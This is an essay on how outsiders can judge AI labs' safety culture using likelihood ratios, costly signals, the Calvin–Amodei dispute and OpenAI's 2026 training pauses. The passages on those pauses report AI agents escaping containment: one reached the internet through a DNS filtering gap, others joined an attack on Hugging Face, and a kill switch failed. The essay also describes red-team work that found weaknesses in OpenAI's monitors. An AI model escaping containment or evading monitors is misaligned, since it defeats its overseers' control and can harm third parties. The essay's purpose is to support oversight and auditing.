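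### How the likelihood ratio works

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation at a lab with a sound safety culture divided by its probability at a lab with an unsound one. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence that the culture is sound, and a ratio of one-tenth is equally strong evidence that it is unsound. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, however memorable it is.

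To use the ratio, a reader states an opinion as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 are a 50% chance, and odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance (3 / (3 + 1)).

Suppose an observer asks employees whether staff can stop a launch that looks unsafe. Using illustrative figures, 90% would say yes at a sound lab. At an unsound lab, 40% would still say yes, perhaps because they have read the policy and never seen anyone try to use it. A yes from one randomly chosen employee has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the probability that the lab is sound from 50% to 69%.

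If the observer picks five employees at random and all five say yes, the ratio is 2.25 to the fifth power, or about 58. The chance of five yeses is 59% at the sound lab and 1% at the unsound one. A reader who began with even odds should be about 98% sure that the lab is sound, and a sceptic who began at 10% should be more than 86% sure.

If the company chooses the five, an unsound lab with 1,000 employees has about 400 who would say yes, and its press officer needs only five of them. Either lab could produce the same five interviews, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reader should stay near 50%.

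By contrast, a "no" can keep most of its weight as evidence even when the company picks the interviewees. In a random sample, 10% of staff at the sound lab and 60% at the unsound one would say no, a ratio of 1 to 6. If the company picks the interviewees, few will say no at either lab, but the press officer will occasionally choose an unhappy employee by mistake, and will do so more often at a lab with more unhappy staff. If 2% of hand-picked employees say no at the sound lab and 10% at the unsound one, the ratio is 1 to 5.

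| What the observer hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the lab is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Five random employees, all yes | 58 | 98% |
| Five random employees, four yes and one no | 4.3 | 81% |
| Five random employees, three yes and two no | 0.32 | 24% |
| Five hand-picked employees, all yes | Between 1 and 1.5 | 50–60% |
| One hand-picked employee, who says no | 0.2 | 17% |

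When the company chooses the interviewees, their reassurances lose nearly all their value as evidence, but their dissent keeps most of its value. Readers of an account of an escorted visit can therefore skim the praise and look for remarks that the press officer would have preferred to cut. Dissent is weaker evidence when the company is happy to display it. Managers at the company Kunda studied, for example, cited engineers' mockery as proof of openness. If a lab introduces every visitor to the same approved critic, the likelihood ratio returns to about 1, meaning that visitors would be about equally likely to hear that criticism whether the lab's safety culture was good or bad.

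### Why 58 is too high

Multiplying the five ratios assumes that the employees answer independently, but they attend the same meetings. If a manager told everyone last month that anybody can stop a launch, all five answers may repeat that statement.

Even a small chance of this changes the calculation a lot. Suppose that one unsound lab in five has recently given its staff such a briefing, and that 90% of them then repeat it. At the other unsound labs, 27.5% say yes, so the average is still 40%. The chance of five yeses at an unsound lab rises from 1% to about 12%, almost all of it from the labs that briefed their staff. The ratio falls from 58 to about 5, and a reader who would have been 98% sure should be only 83% sure. Interviewing twenty more people would barely help, because they attended the briefing too.

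The 40% is also a guess. If 70% of staff at an unsound lab would say yes, five independent yes answers give a ratio of only 3.5.

An observer can avoid both problems by asking about a specific event. Staff would find it hard to answer "When did someone last stop a launch, and who was it?" from a briefing, and the observer can check their answer against a calendar. The answers may also differ between teams, which would be informative because few organisations have a uniformly good or bad safety culture. NASA, for example, grounded the shuttle over damaged wiring while it was coming to accept foam strikes.

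### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an action that an organisation indifferent to safety would be unlikely to take, because of what it would have to give up. The idea comes from economics. In the 1970s Michael Spence showed that employers could learn something about workers from their degrees even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers found the degrees harder to earn.

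An expensive action is evidence that a lab is careful only if a careless lab would have found it less worthwhile than a careful lab would. Paying a large legal settlement reveals nothing about care, since both kinds of lab have to pay. The action must also concern how the lab handles danger, because a company could give billions to charity and still rush its safety tests.

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI labs, so any ranking of signals depends on guesses about how often a careless lab would produce each one. A reasonable order, from strongest to weakest, is:

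| Rank | Signal | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff used their power to stop work | It costs time and revenue, so a careless lab would rarely do it unless outsiders forced it to |
| 2 | Treatment of people who objected | Colleagues learn from it whether to speak up, but outsiders often cannot establish the facts |
| 3 | Near-miss reports and what followed | Repairs after small warnings show attention before anyone is hurt, but the number of reports is ambiguous |
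| 4 | Gaps between private and public documents | The company wrote both versions, so it can hardly dispute them; they reveal more about its honesty than its decisions |
| 5 | Computing power delivered to safety teams, against what the company promised | Products could have used the same chips, and an auditor can check the amount; nobody may have acted on the results |
| 6 | Number of safety staff | Salaries cost money, but a company can relabel jobs or hire people and give them no authority |
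| 7 | Voiced anxiety | It depends mostly on whom the company hired |
| 8 | Talk about the mission | It is free, and every lab does it |

The top three in the ranking are close. A single stoppage could be an easy case, like NASA's wiring problem, whereas a long series of near misses includes ambiguous cases like the ones NASA handled badly. Near-miss reports rank lower mainly because they are hard to interpret without knowing how the lab followed up. A lab with no reports has either been very lucky or isn't looking for near misses. A lab with 200 reports may be more dangerous than a lab with 10, or its staff may be more willing to report.

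OpenAI employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The resulting record would help an observer, who could ask how many incidents staff have flagged, how many the company published, and how often the group sided with the person who wanted to publish. If the group has never sided with that person, the procedure is probably a formality.

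The computing power a lab gives to safety work is stronger evidence of its safety culture than headcount, because computing power is scarcer and easier to audit. The obvious test is OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to the team Jan Leike helped lead, since an auditor with the allocation records could determine in an afternoon how much the team received. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is a lot of computing power for monitoring, but OpenAI built the system after its agents had attacked another company, when a careless lab might also have built one to avoid a second scandal.

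### The argument between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The leak set off an argument that month between Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, and Amodei over which of Anthropic's actions had required sacrifice. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today.

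Calvin responded with a list of nine actions that troubled him. Mowshowitz records that Amodei answered that the past year's commercially costly safety measures "far outweigh" those actions.

Amodei admitted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of his examples. Conversely, a careful company might have had good reasons to do several of the things Calvin cited.

| Action | Cited by | Rival reading | Weight |
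|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filters against biological weapons | Amodei | Any lab would fear the lawsuits | Moderate, in Anthropic's favour |
| Delaying the Mythos model | Amodei | Anthropic might have had to wait anyway, for example for computing power | Moderate if Anthropic had a free choice, otherwise little |
| Supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety | Amodei | Large labs can afford rules that burden smaller ones | Small, in its favour |
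| Supporting limits on chip exports | Amodei | They hold back Chinese competitors | Small, in its favour |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Amodei | It buys goodwill | Very small, because it does not concern how Anthropic handles danger |
| Designing its own chips and agreeing $500 billion of computing deals | Calvin | Every lab that competes at the frontier needs chips | Disputed |
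| Dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally | Calvin | A rigid promise may be unwise when rivals keep going | Moderate, against Anthropic |
| Circulating the draft bill | Calvin | Companies have to propose something that can pass | Moderate, against Anthropic |

The biological filters deserve some weight because they affect customers every day. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be attacker will also refuse some legitimate biologists, who may pay a competitor instead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in its own trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. A lab worried only about lawsuits might have settled for a weaker filter.

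The delay to Mythos could be stronger evidence, but outsiders know too little about it to tell. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to act. If Anthropic could not have released Mythos sooner, the delay had a likelihood ratio of about 1 even though it was expensive.

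Comparing Anthropic with a rival can help separate principle from self-interest. Limits on chip exports to China should benefit American labs in similar ways, yet Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting the limits. A company in Anthropic's position would therefore not automatically support them. The comparison is rough, since the two companies may have different customers and different political allies in Washington.

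The two lists conflict on regulation. Anthropic publicly encouraged California to pass SB 53, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version at a politically dangerous time. In June 2026 he proposed letting the government block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that protected its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The leaked bill gave critics a better argument, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a system.

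Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see them. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for, even if it would prefer something better.

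Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Politicians usually weaken a company's proposals anyway, so a company that wanted strong rules had little reason to start with weak ones. The draft is also fairly strong evidence because it shows a gap between what a company writes for the public and what it writes for a small private audience. But a lobbying team wrote it, and the people who test Anthropic's models may never have seen it.

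People disagree about what the chip purchases and computing deals show because they disagree about what a sound lab would do. Amodei defends both as ordinary business and as part of what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the frontier so that its safety practices put pressure on competitors. Someone who accepts this would expect a sound lab to buy as many chips as an unsound one, giving a ratio of about 1. Someone who believes a sound lab would refuse to race will find the same purchases damning. More evidence about the purchases cannot settle this disagreement.

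Both men also chose their examples. Amodei had reason to leave out any safety measure that Anthropic rejected as too expensive, and Calvin had no reason to look for quiet decisions that went well. Combining their examples is therefore no more representative than interviewing five people picked by the company and five picked by its critics. An evaluator inside Anthropic could do better by listing every model release in the past year and recording what happened each time safety work threatened to delay one, which neither Calvin nor the public can do.

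### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training on a search task reached the internet. OpenAI had meant it to search only a stored copy of the web. But the model could use a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and it sent questions to a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering.

OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to attack its own systems in search of others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the dates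 of the pause as 20 September to 1 October.

On the favourable reading, OpenAI used its power to stop work, which is the strongest signal in the ranking. It halted its most valuable research for eleven days because an escaped model had sent questions to a chatbot, a fairly harmless act, and it published a technical report within a week. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has since described the pause as a competitive disadvantage. A company that cared only about speed might have closed the model's escape route overnight and carried on.

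The sceptical reading begins with July, when thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and announced new protections on 18 August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the September escape suggested these protections were insufficient. OpenAI had designed some of them so that a model could not gain unauthorised internet access through a single compromised service. It had only begun to introduce them in August, so they may not yet have covered the search task, but in that case OpenAI was training a very capable model without them.

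OpenAI was also under great pressure by then. The press had been reporting new incidents for weeks, Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council in the week of the announcement, and METR's president submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack on 30 September. Even a careless company might have paused then, because carrying on would have looked terrible.

OpenAI had also not always been quick to disclose. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports OpenAI's explanation that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Kahn adds that Transluce had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI did not respond to questions about it.

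A reader should weigh the pause together with the escape that caused it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second escape so soon after new protections would happen at 30% of sound labs and 60% of unsound ones, a ratio of 0.5. After such an escape, with the press watching, suppose 90% of sound labs and 50% of unsound ones would pause, a ratio of 1.8. The product is 0.9, so the whole episode should leave the reader's opinion almost unchanged. A reader would judge OpenAI too favorably by counting only the pause, or too harshly by counting only the escape.

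Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the August measures that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. A temporary pause is still informative, since even a very careful lab would normally restart once it had fixed the fault. The important observation is how the lab decided that the fault was fixed.

An observer with access to OpenAI's records could learn much more from the episode than the public has. In August the company had set a standard that staff should pause work after a serious alert if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The logs for 20 September should show when the alert reached someone and when the run stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which makes those times more important. The observer could also find out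 who argued against extending the pause to the other models, how long the extension took, and what evidence staff had on 1 October that both conditions for restarting were met. OpenAI wrote those conditions down before it restarted, which NASA seldom did with the O-rings, so an observer could tell whether anyone had loosened them.

Some of what followed is encouraging. By November OpenAI had a system that could halt a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction and would also stop the model's output if the system itself became unavailable, which looks like a response to the failed switch. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing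 any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI had also let outsiders attack its monitoring. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing so and found several new weaknesses. The invitation counts in OpenAI's favour, but the weaknesses are a concern because its reasoning about safety before the September escape had depended on monitors catching whatever the network restrictions missed.

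A smaller pause earlier in the summer may be better evidence than the famous one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, while some employees were trying it out, in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access. No journalist or senator was asking about that model, so a careless lab would have had less reason to stop. But OpenAI also had less to lose by pausing, and the public knows about the pause only because the company chose to publish a success. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI conceded that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That admission is useful because it does the company no credit.

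### Letting the observer choose

In both cases, readers would want records that only the lab holds. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by contributors from 27 organisations and several independent researchers, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more confidential information and lets them rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any company deception serious enough to affect their findings.

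Auditors would have access to several of the stronger signals, including records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of its governance bodies, and interviews with staff. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit if labs had to buy more audits, but the case for looking beyond finished models does not depend on their motives.

An observer with deep access to a lab can still see a selective sample of it. For evidence about safety culture, who chooses that sample matters as much as how secret the material is.

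The first term of an access agreement should let the observer draw interviewees at random from a full staff list. The company could exclude people for stated reasons, such as illness, and the observer would publish how many people the company excluded and how many declined. No manager or press officer would attend the interviews.

If a tenth of the staff knew about a suppressed warning, twenty random interviews would have an 88% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one employee in a hundred knew, the chance would be 18%. One in a hundred is still fifty people in a company of 5,000, so a random sample can easily miss something serious. The observer should interview additional people from the teams that test and release models, and let any employee make contact without the company's knowledge.

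For daily work, the equivalent is to sit in on randomly chosen meetings. The observer would pick them from the company calendar at short notice, much as Gujarat's back-checkers arrived at factories unannounced. But an observer can rarely tell from one meeting that a standard has moved, as it did at DeepNetwork. A better method would be to pick a few releases or large training runs at random and follow each through its meetings and documents, from the first safety test to the decision. Random selection would also prevent the problem with Calvin's and Amodei's lists.

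### Questions, refusals and a return visit

Observers can select evidence too. A reporter who hoped to find a reckless company could ask forty questions and publish the three answers that fit. To prevent this, the observer should write down a core set of questions before the visit, lodge them with somebody independent, and publish the results for all of them. Using the same core at several labs would allow the first fair comparison between them. Suitable questions would concern events:

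- When did someone last delay a launch or a training run for safety reasons, and for how long?
- In the past six months, has your team shortened a safety test to meet a deadline?
- Who last raised an unwelcome result, and what is that person doing now?
- What result would make your team stop its current project?

The company should not see these questions in advance, or it could brief its staff. It will know them by the second visit, but an invented delay would be hard to reconcile with the records. The core set should also be short, because ethnographers often learn most from what they had not thought to ask about, such as the fading disappointment over a 30% score.

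The access agreement should be public, along with a list of every refusal and redaction. The list is most useful if it also gives the report's total number of findings, because three redactions are unlikely to matter in a report with 200 findings but could remove the main point of a report with five. For each redaction, the observer should give the category, the company's reason, and whether the observer agreed. The list should also include refused interviews, meetings and documents, as well as OpenAI's refusals under Apollo's attestation rule.

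Finally, the agreement should guarantee a return visit, perhaps a year later and again after any serious incident. The observer could then check whether repairs had lasted and whether the people who had raised problems were still there. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends periodic deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major changes. METR has in effect made such visits to Anthropic, with reviews in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026, but each time at Anthropic's invitation. If a lab had to commit to the second visit before the first began, it couldn't punish a harsh report by not inviting the observer back.

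### Secrets, security and candour

Labs have good reasons to resist some of this access. A competitor could learn a great deal from a meeting about how to train a model, and an observer who carelessly disclosed what was said could harm the lab more than prolonged bad publicity would.

Observers of safety culture rarely need the valuable part, though. They need to know that a team cut a test from two weeks to three days, and can leave out what the test measured. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already provide for a secure on-site workplace, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods. If the date of a postponed launch would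 help a rival, the observer could publish it six months later.

Theft is a more serious worry, since attackers have already probed METR's systems. Observers of safety culture should not have access to the models' weights, the numbers that make a model work and that a thief would most want. They could read documents on the company's machines and take away only handwritten notes. This would slow the work, and an observer could still be careless or take a bribe, as could any of the lab's employees.

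The hardest objection is that observation makes people less candid. Engineers who know that a stranger may join a meeting could move difficult conversations to a private call. Some would, but they have deadlines, and performing for months is tiring. Choosing interviewees at random also protects them, because an employee whose name is drawn attracts less attention than one who asks to see the evaluators.

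Observers should explain to staff the limits of any confidentiality they promise. Boston College recorded interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries who expected their interviews to stay secret until they died, but the US government subpoenaed the recordings in 2011 and the college had to hand some over. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped, and lawyers in such a case might want an observer's notebooks. Observers can't honestly promise to remove this risk, but they can reduce it by keeping names out of their notes and destroying the key that links notes to people.

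Confidentiality also makes findings harder to check, which is the problem Apollo's attestation rule is meant to solve. A less restrictive rule would let the observer publish a claim if two employees from different teams separately described the same event, or if one employee's account matched a document. The company could correct factual errors before publication, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, and add a reply if it still disagreed. Some mistakes would get through, but readers could allow for them more easily than for findings that were never published.

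One reason for a careful lab to accept these terms, rather than invite a friendly reporter, is that hand-picked interviews would earn it almost no credit. They are about as likely to go well at a careless lab as at a careful one, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. Interviews with randomly chosen staff would harm a careless lab far more than a careful one, which is Spence's condition for a costly signal. Agreeing to them would therefore be evidence of care, even before the observer had spoken to anyone.

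A lab's refusal of terms of access would be weaker evidence, because careful labs have secrets too. Its weight would depend on which term the lab refused. A lab that would not let observers copy documents could easily be protecting its research, but refusing only interviews without a manager in the room would be much harder to excuse.
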